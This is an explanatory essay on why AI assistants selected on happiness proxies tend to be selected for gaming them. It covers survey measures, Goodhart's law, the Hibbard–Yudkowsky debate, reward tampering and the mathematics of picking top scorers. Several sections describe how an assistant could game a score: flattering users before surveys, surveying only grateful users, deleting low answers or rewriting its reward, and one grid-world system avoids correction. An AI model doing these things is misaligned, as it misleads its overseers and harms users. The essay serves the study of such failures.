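# Why AI systems competing to maximise happiness could be selected for gaming the happiness measure

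## Happiness measures and contests between AI systems

Companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT tend to keep the versions that people respond to best. When that response is some sign of happiness, the assistants are in effect competing to make people happy. But nobody can observe happiness directly, so companies and researchers rely on indirect measures such as survey answers or thumbs-up ratings. An assistant can sometimes score higher on these measures without making people any happier. Companies may then keep the assistant that is best at getting high ratings over the one that does people the most good.

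The target of a contest is what its organisers want to raise, here people's actual happiness or wellbeing. The measure, or score, is the number they observe. A measure that stands in for something unobservable is a proxy. Gaming means raising the score in ways that do not raise the target, whether or not the system intends it. Selection means keeping, copying, rewarding or deploying the systems or behaviours that score best, and selection pressure is how strongly the score determines which ones are selected.

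### What happiness can mean

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, separates three components of subjective wellbeing. Affect is how a person feels over a particular period, such as yesterday. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life or some part of it. Eudaimonia is a person's sense that they are living well and that what they do is worthwhile. All three are states of mind, and the OECD treats them as one part of wellbeing more broadly, which also includes income, health, knowledge, safety and social connections.

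A person can do well on one component and badly on another. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI companies should offer a mode built for long-term wellbeing, gives the examples of a woman in labour who is in great pain and extremely happy, and a smoker who enjoys smoking but disdains the habit. Philosophers also disagree about which good ultimately matters. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Tomašev, Ktena and colleagues, 2024) describes three positions. Hedonism equates wellbeing with the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theories equate it with people getting what they want, and objective list theories hold that things like knowledge and deep relationships are good for people however they feel about them.

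The choice of target determines what counts as gaming. Suppose an assistant tells a user that a weak business plan is brilliant, and the user spends a cheerful evening. The assistant has achieved its target if that target is the evening's pleasure, but it has raised only the score if the target is how the user's life goes over the next year. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it.

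### What the common measures record

One of the four standard questions in British official surveys is "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?", which people answer from 0 ("not at all happy") to 10 ("completely happy") (What Works Wellbeing, 2020). Another uses a similar scale for satisfaction with life nowadays, but it measures something different. The interviewer notes in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) explain that the life satisfaction question is meant to elicit a considered judgement, not the respondent's current emotional state. Because yesterday may have been unusual, the OECD reserves questions about it for surveys of at least 2,000 people, and ideally 5,000, so that the odd days average out.

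Rating buttons, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies, record only the user's approval of one answer at the moment of reading. Anderson and colleagues point out that regret, progress towards a goal or a better relationship may not appear until days or weeks later, and platforms rarely follow up.

A camera could in principle measure happiness from people's faces, without anyone asking how they feel. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, filmed 163 Dutch speakers as they recounted times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinctive feature of only eight. Nine others had different characteristic movements, such as a turn of the head for interest, and five had none that the analysis could detect. Because the analysis compared positive emotions with one another, it doesn't show how well a smile separates a happy person from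 an unhappy one. Older evidence on that question is discouraging. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a pooled analysis of 76 studies covering six emotions, including happiness. The correlation between the expected facial expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31, and people showed the expected expression only about 22% of the time.

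Continued use is the easiest measure to collect, since companies already track it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it checks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, so usage figures are hard to interpret even for the company. People also return to things that do them no good. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI in two waves, found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through reduced interaction with other people. The chatbots may not have caused this, but the association makes heavy use a poor sign of happiness. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) are similarly cautious about platform data in general, describing the research on whether behaviour can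 replace people's own reports as limited and inconclusive.

### How closely a measure tracks happiness

In psychology, a construct is the attribute that a test is designed to measure, such as happiness. Construct validity is how closely a measure tracks its construct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, in a primer on the theory, that validity strictly belongs to the way people interpret and use a score, not to the test itself. For example, the "happy yesterday" question may be good for comparing regions of a country but bad for choosing between assistants that talk to the respondents every day.

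A measure can lack validity in two main ways. It may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct under-representation. For example, a question about yesterday's mood omits friendships, health and how the person will fare next year. The score may also change for reasons unrelated to what is being measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of AI tools that raise people's test scores through fluent or wordy text without improving the skill being tested. Similarly, people may give higher answers in a happiness survey because they want to be polite.

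Researchers check for such failures by testing whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and whether it predicts what the construct should predict (predictive validity). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, lists both. Survey questions do rather well on these tests. The OECD cites findings that job dissatisfaction predicts people leaving their jobs and that marital dissatisfaction predicts divorce. Easier measures often do worse. Tomašev and colleagues describe a trade-off between validity and ease of measurement, and cite a study of people towards the end of life in which illness, a plausible and fairly objective proxy, accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing.

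Evidence of this kind comes mostly from settings in which nobody had much to gain from changing a respondent's answer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that associations found in past data may not hold once someone acts on them, unless they are causal. They also expect users to adapt to their assistants, sometimes so much that the original measure is no longer informative. In one study they cite, people using deliberately degraded versions of a search system succeeded as often as people using the original because they had changed how they searched, so success rates alone would have hidden the difference in quality.

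### Three forms of selection

Training is one form of contest, in which the competitors are behaviours inside a single model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two replies and mark the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like it. If raters tend to prefer validation, the model comes to validate more, even if no engineer wanted that.

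A developer may also choose among finished versions. In an A/B test, the company gives two versions to different groups of users and releases the one with better results. Anderson and colleagues observe that nearly all such loops use per-user measures of engagement or satisfaction, while effects on other people are audited later, if at all.

Markets and leaderboards select among whole products. Customers renew some subscriptions and cancel others, and public rankings send new users to the top product. OpenAI presents this as a reason for trust, arguing that people will want to subscribe long term if ChatGPT genuinely helps them. The argument holds to the extent that people can tell what has helped them.

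Van der Maden and colleagues note that wellbeing changes slowly while AI optimisation cycles are fast. A company that revises a model every few weeks has to base its choices on signals that arrive in that time, which are mostly ratings and usage.

### An example contest

In a simple contest, a developer runs many AI assistants and assigns each one a random group of users. After some weeks, each assistant asks its users the British survey question, "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?", and reports their answers, from 0 to 10, to the developer. The developer averages each assistant's answers, copies the assistant with the highest average and discards the others. Because the groups are random, any difference in how happy they are at the start is due to chance.

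One way to win is to make people happier. There are at least five others.

The first is luck. A group may happen to contain more contented people, or to answer on a sunny day, and the assistant with the best luck has an advantage regardless of what it does.

An assistant can also neglect anything the happiness question doesn't cover. It might lift people's moods each evening but never encourage them to do dull or uncomfortable things that would benefit them a year later, such as getting a medical check-up or making an overdue apology.

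A third way to game the measure is to influence how people answer. Survey researchers have long known that answers can change when happiness doesn't. The OECD advises against asking about happiness right after anything that stirs strong emotions, because the earlier topic affects the answer. It also reports that people give higher answers on average by telephone than face to face, and lower ones in web surveys, although the web difference is sometimes small. If the same is true when an AI makes the call, an assistant that phones its users will score higher than an equally helpful one that sends them a form.

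An AI system can raise its happiness score just as effectively by influencing who answers. Dissatisfied users may leave before the survey, or an assistant may mainly survey people who have just thanked it. Official surveys require a representative sample for this reason.

Lastly, an assistant that passes on the answers can change the record, for instance by dropping the zeros as presumed typing errors.

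Influencing the answers, influencing who gives them and altering the record are all measurement manipulation, meaning gaming that acts on the measuring itself. In neglect, by contrast, the assistant leaves the survey alone and directs its effort only towards what the survey covers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction. In its "Goodhart regime", a system shifts effort from unmeasured things to measured ones, and an organiser can respond by measuring more. In its "Campbell regime", the system degrades the evaluation by making its own output harder to assess. The paper proves results for the first regime and offers only conjectures about the second.

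### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Both regimes take their names from social science. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control the economy. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once it becomes a goal. The related Campbell's law emphasises corruption. It holds that the more a social indicator influences decisions, the more people will try to distort it, and the more it will distort the activity it monitors.

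In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split the law into four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal G and so keeps only the options whose metric M exceeds a threshold. In the example contest, the developer is the regulator and the assistants are the options.

In the regressional variant, the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise. Selecting for a high M partly selects for high noise, so the winner's score will usually overstate what the winner achieves. In the example contest, an assistant averages 8.1 partly because its group happened to include several people who had just come back from holiday. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic effect and the mildest-looking, and one that affects every imperfect metric.

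The extremal variant concerns unusual scores. Among ordinary assistants, those whose users answer 7 may really have happier users than those whose users answer 6. An assistant whose users nearly all answer 10 could work very differently, for example by steering people away from demanding friends, difficult news and anything else that might spoil their day. The harm here comes from neglecting what the question omits, and it may be small until selection reaches the extremes. Sometimes the instrument is at fault. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limits, and a happiness scale that stops at 10 also has a limit.

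In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose a developer notices that users who talk about happy memories also report happier days, and instructs every assistant to bring up a happy memory just before the survey. The correlation existed because happy people reminisce more, so the instruction raises users' survey answers but may not make their days any happier. In the most direct subtype, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the regulator changes the measure itself, as when a teacher who wants pupils to learn simply changes their grades.

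The adversarial variant needs a second party with goals of its own. The standard illustration is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. An assistant whose survival depends on its happiness score has a similar incentive. It could raise the score without making anyone happier by surveying only grateful users or tampering with the record.

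The five ways to win match the four variants only loosely, because the variants depend on who does what. Bringing up a happy memory just before the survey is causal Goodhart if the developer orders it and adversarial Goodhart if an assistant arrives at it alone. The result can look adversarial even if the assistant has nothing like a plan. If a hundred assistants differ by accident in when they ask the survey question, and one happens to ask right after a compliment, that assistant will tend to win and be copied.

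### When the winner is not the most helpful

Assume for simplicity that wellbeing, like the survey answers, fits on a scale from 0 to 10. Let T be the average wellbeing an assistant would bring about if it served everyone, and S its score. Then

S = T + L + B,

where L is luck, which averages out to zero over many repetitions, and B is everything that pushes the score away from the target in a consistent direction: neglect of what the question omits, and the three kinds of measurement manipulation. Suppose assistant X helps people more than assistant Y does. Y still beats X whenever

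(L + B for Y) − (L + B for X) > (T for X) − (T for Y).

In a made-up example, system X raises people's happiness to 7.2 and system Y raises it to 7.0, but Y asks people to rate their happiness right after complimenting them, which adds 0.3 to its score. If both systems are equally lucky, Y wins by 7.3 to 7.2.

An error that all the assistants share does not affect their ranking. If every assistant's users overstate their happiness by half a point, the best assistant still wins. The ranking's reliability depends on how much the errors differ between assistants, compared with how much the assistants differ in the good they do. An excellent assistant can still beat several useless ones despite a fair amount of gaming, but when the assistants are nearly equal, a small difference in error may decide the winner.

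An advantage gained by luck also disappears when the winner's copies meet new groups of people. But if an assistant won by asking people how happy they were right after complimenting them, its copies will keep doing this and keep the advantage.

An assistant that wins without being the best may still be good. The loss is the best assistant's T minus the winner's T. It can be small, as with X and Y, or so large that people would have been better off with an assistant picked at random. Whether the loss is small or large as selection grows stronger depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) therefore separates cases where further optimisation stays useful from those where it becomes useless or harmful.

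## Thought experiments about machines rewarded for human happiness

The idea of rewarding machines for human happiness predates today's AI assistants. Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed it in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, as a way to keep people safe from machines far more intelligent than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that such a machine would earn its reward in ways nobody wanted. The two argued by email in 2003 and 2006. In 2012 Hibbard conceded an error, though not over Yudkowsky's best-known example.

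### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard wanted an alternative to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that rules are ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes in them, as a lawyer would. He preferred to give machines emotions that would guide their learning, most importantly love for all humans.

Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the finished recogniser into more complex machines as a source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and value those predictions. The recogniser's reading is the measure of the target, people's happiness.

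Hibbard himself saw that a machine maximising average human happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, since each death would raise the average. Similarly, an assistant's average satisfaction score rises if dissatisfied users leave before the survey. Hibbard's remedy was to model the machine's values on the love of a mother, who values each child and focuses on those with the greatest need.

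### Drugs, mannequins and smiley faces

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a May 2003 post to the SL4 mailing list, Hibbard (2003) turned the proposal into a draft regulation. Any learning machine above a certain computing power would have human happiness as its only initial reward, and experts on human behaviour would train the recogniser. Yudkowsky replied the same day that "euphoride", evidently an imaginary drug, would satisfy it, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the machine would seem to work for as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people or expected to lose the fight.

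Hibbard (2003) replied that intelligence consists in predicting the long-term effects of behaviour. An intelligent machine would therefore come to associate happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with conditions such as loneliness and drug addiction. He gave the example that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but never considers drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

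The example is weaker than it looks, because Hibbard presumably wants his wife to be happy and values the sound as a sign of it, whereas the machine is rewarded for the reading itself. Thinking further ahead would help the machine find whatever keeps the reading high for longest, which could be a permanent supply of the drug.

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure. He asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if a machine with such a recogniser had the power to do it.

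In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that such a recogniser would not mistake a smiley for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

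Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an old idea. In a 2004 paper he had proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded by people's agreement. The second would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for happiness as recognised by the first. In a message of 7 June, Hibbard (2006) disowned the fixed recogniser and listed six conditions for a fair test case. One was that the machine should count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it could not gain by killing unhappy people. Another was that it should model what makes each person happy in the long term.

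Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, thought that this machine would fail too, because it could permanently switch on the pleasure centres in people's brains. Hibbard (2006) answered that the machine should judge happiness by expressions of long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. He wrote that most people would not regard someone with permanently active pleasure centres as satisfied with life, because they look for things like love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation. This moves the target from affect towards life evaluation and eudaimonia, and rules out a drug that only produces pleasure. But Powell had also suggested that the machine might switch on the "satisfaction centers", and Hibbard's answer dealt only with pleasure.

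### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered the charge of contradiction by separating the ability to tell things apart from the ability to classify them. He agreed that a superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley from a smiling person. Comparing pixels will distinguish even two photographs of the same smiling person. But the picture alone does not settle whether the smiley belongs in the class that earns a reward, because that depends on the rule the recogniser learned from its training examples.

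Suppose the examples are several human smiles marked "plus" and some dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". The rules "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all of them. The rules classify a molecular smiley differently, but the examples do not include one. Yudkowsky argued that extra computing power doesn't help, because the new pictures contain no information about the designers' preference for the first rule.

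In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) illustrates the same mistake with an old parable. Researchers train a program to spot tanks hidden among trees, using photographs of tanks from a cloudy day and photographs of empty woods from a sunny one. The program passes a test on photographs the researchers held back, but performs poorly on new ones because it has learned to recognise brightness.

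Designers can usually correct an error like this once they notice it. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that with a superintelligence they would notice too late. A weak machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to mark them as wrong. Once the machine can make them, it can produce so many that they outweigh its designers' frowns. He thought the two-layer design had the same fault, except that the machine would make tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of smileys.

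In his last reply, Hibbard (2006) pointed out that people agree on most classifications and rely on that agreement to understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded when they agreed with its classifications, and almost everyone agrees that a smiley is not a human. He thought nobody could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, so a design that made friendliness more likely was about as good as one could get.

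Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about intelligence, because a single rule that fits the examples but misclassifies the smiley refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees the right classification. But one counterexample doesn't show how often real recognisers fail, and neither man had data on that. A recogniser trained on people's judgements of dolls, smileys and drugged patients might classify nearly all such cases correctly.

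Soares explains why even a rare failure could matter when a machine searches hard for the highest reading. He describes outcomes by the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size and their average moral worth. In ordinary life nearly all such objects are people, roughly two metres tall, so counting them works well enough. But a machine that maximises the count has no reason to keep size or moral worth at their usual values. The highest counts come from very small objects with very little moral worth, which makes this a case of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

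### What Hibbard conceded in 2012

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledged that the machine "will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" so that it can more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He said this was true of the 2001 column and of the 2004 and 2008 versions of the idea. He did not accept the claim about smiley faces, writing that he had already explained what was wrong with it and that admitting the "true error" made it moot.

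Soares argues that Hibbard's machine would mostly produce cheap animatronics that mimic happy people, and adds in a footnote that Hibbard has since acknowledged "this flaw". But the 2012 note describes a different flaw, in which the machine alters real people.

The two objections need different remedies. If the machine has learned the wrong concept of happiness, it falsely gives high readings to mannequins or smileys. A recogniser that classified things as people do would correct this. But a machine with the right concept can still change people until almost anything satisfies them, and its high readings would then be accurate.

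Suppose a perfect recogniser measures life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and a woman scores 6. Better housing and more company would raise her score to 7. An operation that left her content with anything would raise it to 9. That score would be correct, so a more accurate recogniser would not lower it.

Drugs can raise either objection. A better recogniser will detect when a drug makes people smile while they feel nothing, but if the drug makes them sincerely and lastingly satisfied, the recogniser will correctly classify them as satisfied.

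The operation is not gaming if the target is satisfaction as a state of mind, because it achieves that target. People appalled by the result are then objecting to the target. But if the target is a life that goes well by the standards people held before the machine altered them, the operation is gaming, because it raises only the score.

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, also from 2012, adopted the second kind of target. In simplified notation, let *h* be the life a person goes on to lead, *u*(now) the person's values when the machine starts work, and *u*(later) their values afterwards. A machine that maximises

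*u*(later) applied to *h*

can gain by improving the life or by changing the values. Hibbard replaced this with

*u*(now) applied to *h*,

which removes the gain from changing the values. His ratings run from 0 to 1. The woman might rate life after the operation at 0.2 today, although her altered self would rate it at 0.9. If both selves would rate the life with better housing at 0.7, the first formula favours the operation and the second favours the housing. Hibbard also fixed the list of people whose values count, so that the machine could not gain by creating people who are easier to please.

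The method would require a first system to learn a model of every person without acting on the world. A second system would have those models rate possible futures, and would periodically relearn people's values, since people change for reasons of their own. Looking back on the paper, Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, still considered it an open question how people today would value futures in which their values had changed.

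### Paths from an action to the score

Soares expects designers to fail if they try to forbid each bad strategy as they think of it, because the machine will search for another. If they ban animatronics, it drugs people, and if they ban drugs, it acts directly on the pleasure centres of the brain.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to look for these paths in advance. It uses a diagram with one node for the system's decision, another for the quantity the system maximises, and further nodes for whatever else matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can influence the second. The system can have a reason to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to that thing and on to the quantity it maximises. In one example, a recommender system chooses posts to get clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people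 click on what interests them, and also through users' opinions, because polarising content can make a user click more predictably. The designers want the system to use only the direct path.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to the reward itself. It distinguishes the reward the designers intend from the reward the system observes. A system can tamper with the reward function, which turns information into reward, or with the information that goes into it.

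Their illustrations are small grid worlds in which a system should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one, the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the system visits the user, who corrects it. The system can also change the reward settings itself, and one that simply maximises observed reward sets them so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both. In another grid, the system can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with pictures and then going to the goal area.

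The same analysis applies to the example contest, in which assistants survey their own users. At least six paths lead from an assistant's actions to its average score:

- The assistant helps a person have a better day, the person is happier, and the answer rises.
- The assistant pays a compliment just before the question, the person's mood or politeness changes, and the answer rises.
- The assistant prompts grateful users to respond, the mix of respondents changes, and the average rises.
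- The assistant drops the zeros from its report, and the average rises.
- The assistant persuades the developer to ask about the best hour of the day, and the average rises.
- The assistant teaches a person to expect very little, an ordinary day then makes the person happier, and the answer rises.

An assistant can raise the happiness score by helping someone have a better day, but it can also raise the score without making anyone happier. Compliments, selective prompting and dropped zeros change the information that goes into the score, while a new question changes the scoring rule. An assistant that gains from a high score can have a reason to use any of these methods.

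Lowering people's expectations is harder to classify, because it does make them happier. A search for paths that bypass happiness will miss it, as would a perfect recogniser of happiness. The designers have to draw people's standards as a separate node and decide whether they want assistants to influence those standards. Some influence may be welcome, such as helping a perfectionist to be less harsh on themselves.

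Tampering with the information that determines its reward can deprive a system of information it needs. If it navigates by the same camera that determines its reward, covering the lens also stops it from seeing where it is going. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears when the system and the reward function rely on different observations. This is the case in the survey contest, where the assistant has the full conversations and the developer has only the reported answers, so an assistant that corrupts the answers loses no information of its own.

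Most of their remedies rely on one of two ideas. The first is to evaluate future outcomes using the current version of something the system could alter. Hibbard did this with people's values, and Everitt and colleagues do it with the reward function, so that a system gains nothing, as measured by its current reward function, from rewriting that function. But the system's behaviour also depends heavily on how it plans. In the grid world, one version of such a system avoids the user to preserve its mistaken reward function, and goes on collecting rocks. Another, which plans as if its reward function would never change, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

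The second idea is to make people's true preferences the goal and treat their feedback only as evidence. Under certain assumptions, the system's only reason to influence the feedback is then to make it more informative. But the designers must specify how feedback relates to preferences, and if they get this wrong, the system will misread people. The incentive to gather information can also cause trouble, for example if the system interrogates people forcefully about what they want. Neither idea supplies a good definition of the task.

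### From one optimiser to a contest

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. If no path runs from the assistant's decision through the survey record to its score, the assistant has no reason to alter the record to improve its score. If there is a path, the effect may still be too small to matter, as when a compliment barely changes anyone's answer. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a similar result about intention. A system can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility, but not every outcome on such a path is intended. Experiments and field data are needed to find out how often real systems exploit these paths.

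The thought experiments also concern a single optimiser. Hibbard's machine predicts the reward from each possible action and chooses the best one. In a contest, the developer chooses among the assistants, which need not predict anything. Everitt and colleagues remark that competence often comes before comprehension, and leave open whether a system needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit a path.

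A contest can be less dangerous than a single powerful optimiser, because the developer can choose only among the assistants that exist. If none of a hundred assistants alters its records, ranking them cannot favour altering records. But if the developer copies each winner with slight changes and repeats the contest, later rounds can include strategies that no assistant used in the first round.

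## The mathematics of choosing the highest scorer

A contest that keeps the highest scorer favours assistants that do a lot of good, but it also favours assistants whose scores greatly overstate the good they do. Under simple assumptions, one can calculate how much real good and error each contribute to the winning score. Ordinary luck is fairly harmless, but a rare trick that adds a lot to the score can do much more damage, and the danger grows as more assistants compete.

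### How much of a high score is real

As before, T is the wellbeing an assistant would bring about if it served everyone, and S is its score. Luck and bias together make up a single error, E, so

S = T + E.

S, T and E are each measured relative to their averages, so an average assistant has a T of 0 and one with a positive T does more good than average. Suppose T and E each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent, so knowing how much good an assistant does doesn't help predict its error. The developer sees only S and wants to estimate T.

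Try an estimate of the form k × S, where k is a fixed number. If the remainder, T − kS, still tended to rise or fall with S, a different k would do better. The right k therefore makes the covariance between the remainder and S zero. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and variance, written Var, measures how much one quantity varies.) Because T and E are independent, this covariance is

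Var(T) − k × (Var(T) + Var(E)),

which is zero when

k = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

For normal variables, zero covariance means the remainder is independent of S, so it averages zero at every score. The expected T of an assistant with score *s* is therefore k × *s*. This holds for the winner too, because the developer picks the winner by score alone and the other assistants' scores don't help predict the winner's T.

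Suppose 1,000 assistants compete, and T and E each have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1, in arbitrary units. Then k is one half, and scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6. Its T averages half of that, about 2.3.

The winner's score is twice its T, but the contest still selects fairly well. An assistant picked at random would have a T of 0 on average, and a contest with no error would have picked one with a T of 3.2.

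Economists call this overstatement the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win the auction. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review reporting that the winning bids in a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope totalled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totalled $370 million. The review also reports an average winning bid of $10.01 in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00.

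The same thing happens without bidding when someone picks the option with the best estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with describing this "optimizer's curse" in 2006. It also affects technology companies' A/B tests. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues explain that a company overestimates the effect of a product change when it uses the same experiment to choose the change and to estimate its effect. The overestimate grows with the random variation in the results and shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

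A developer who knows k can correct the winner's score by multiplying by it. If every assistant has the same k, correcting all the scores leaves the ranking unchanged. If k differs, ranking by raw scores favours assistants with noisier results. Suppose one assistant scores 4 from a small survey with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 from a large survey with an error variance of 0.25. With Var(T) still at 1, the corrected scores are 1.0 and 1.6, so the second assistant wins.

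Adding competitors raises the winner's expected T, but slowly. The highest of *n* normal draws grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *n*, so going from 1,000 assistants to a million raises expected T only from 2.3 to 3.4.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a similar pattern in language models. They used a large model's ratings as the target and trained smaller reward models to predict them, using up to 300,000 of the large model's comparisons. They then used the smaller models to improve a chatbot's answers. The gain in the target grew with the square root of whichever was smaller, the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the distance the chatbot could move from its original behaviour. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They conclude that reward optimisation resembles choosing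 among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. Because the target was a model's rating, the experiment does not measure any gap between high ratings and people's wellbeing.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state the shrinkage formula for this kind of training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They conclude from it that the target would always rise with the score if independent normal noise were the only problem. In their experiments the target rose and then fell, so there must have been errors of another kind.

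### Adding a trick to the contest

Suppose that ten of the 1,000 assistants have a trick, such as asking the survey question right after a compliment, that raises their score by 5 without making anyone happier. They are otherwise like the rest.

The best of the 990 honest assistants still scores about 4.6. The best of the ten tricksters would score about 2.2 without the trick, because the highest of ten normal draws averages only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The trick raises that to 7.2. A trickster therefore wins more than 99 times in 100, and the winner's T averages half of 2.2, or about 1.1.

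The contest has lost half its value, but the winner is still better than a typical assistant. The trick gives the ten assistants that use it the same advantage, so only T and luck separate them, and the developer is in effect choosing among ten assistants instead of 1,000.

The result is worse if the trick does harm. Suppose it lowers happiness by 2 while still adding 5 to the score, perhaps because the assistant steers people away from friends who might make them feel worse before the survey. The same trickster wins, but its T is now 1.1 − 2, or about −0.9, so the developer would have done better to pick an assistant at random.

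A larger contest is more likely to include a trickster. If each assistant independently has a 1% chance of having the trick, at least one of *n* assistants has it with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table gives this probability and the winner's average T for three contest sizes.

| Assistants | Chance that at least one has the trick | Winner's T, no tricks | Winner's T, trick that does no harm | Winner's T, trick that costs 2 |
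|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.3 | 1.1 | −0.9 |

Without tricks, testing more assistants yields a better winner. With the harmless trick, the number tested makes almost no difference, because the growing chance that the winner used the trick offsets the benefit of a wider search. With the harmful trick, a developer who tests 1,000 assistants ends up with a worse one, on average, than a developer who tests ten.

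Once there are many tricksters, the winner's T slowly starts to rise, because the contest selects the most helpful and luckiest among them. But with the harmful trick, it takes about 25,000 assistants for the average winner to be as good as a random pick again. Without tricks, the winner of a contest that size would have a T of about 2.9.

The 1%, the 5 points and the loss of 2 are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates from real assistants.

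### Light and heavy tails

The effect of extremely strict selection depends partly on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Under a normal curve, which has a light tail, an error of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. Under a power law, which has a heavy tail, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, such as eight.

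Suppose an assistant has an extremely high score. If both T and E have normal tails, the most likely explanation is that both are fairly large, because one enormous value would be much rarer than two moderately large ones. If E has a heavy tail and T does not, the most likely explanation is a single enormous error, and the assistant's T is probably ordinary.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting only the options whose score exceeds a threshold, when the score's error is independent of the target. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the average target of the selected options rises without limit as the threshold does. If the error's tail is heavy, and much heavier than the target's, that average instead returns to the average of all the options, so very strict selection does no better than choosing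 at random.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when target and error are both normal, the correlation between score and target among the top scorers falls towards zero very slowly as selection gets stricter, while their average target value keeps rising. In the contest of 1,000 without tricks, the correlation is 0.71 across all the assistants and only about 0.3 among the top 1%. The score is therefore poor at ranking those top scorers against each other, but selecting them by score was still a good idea, because their average T is 1.9.

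They also consider a target that can only lie between 0 and 1. With errors from an exponential distribution, which thins out more slowly than a normal curve, the target rises and then levels off as selection gets stronger. With power-law errors, it rises, then falls sharply back to the unselected average. During the fall, score and target are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so assistants that score higher tend to do less good.

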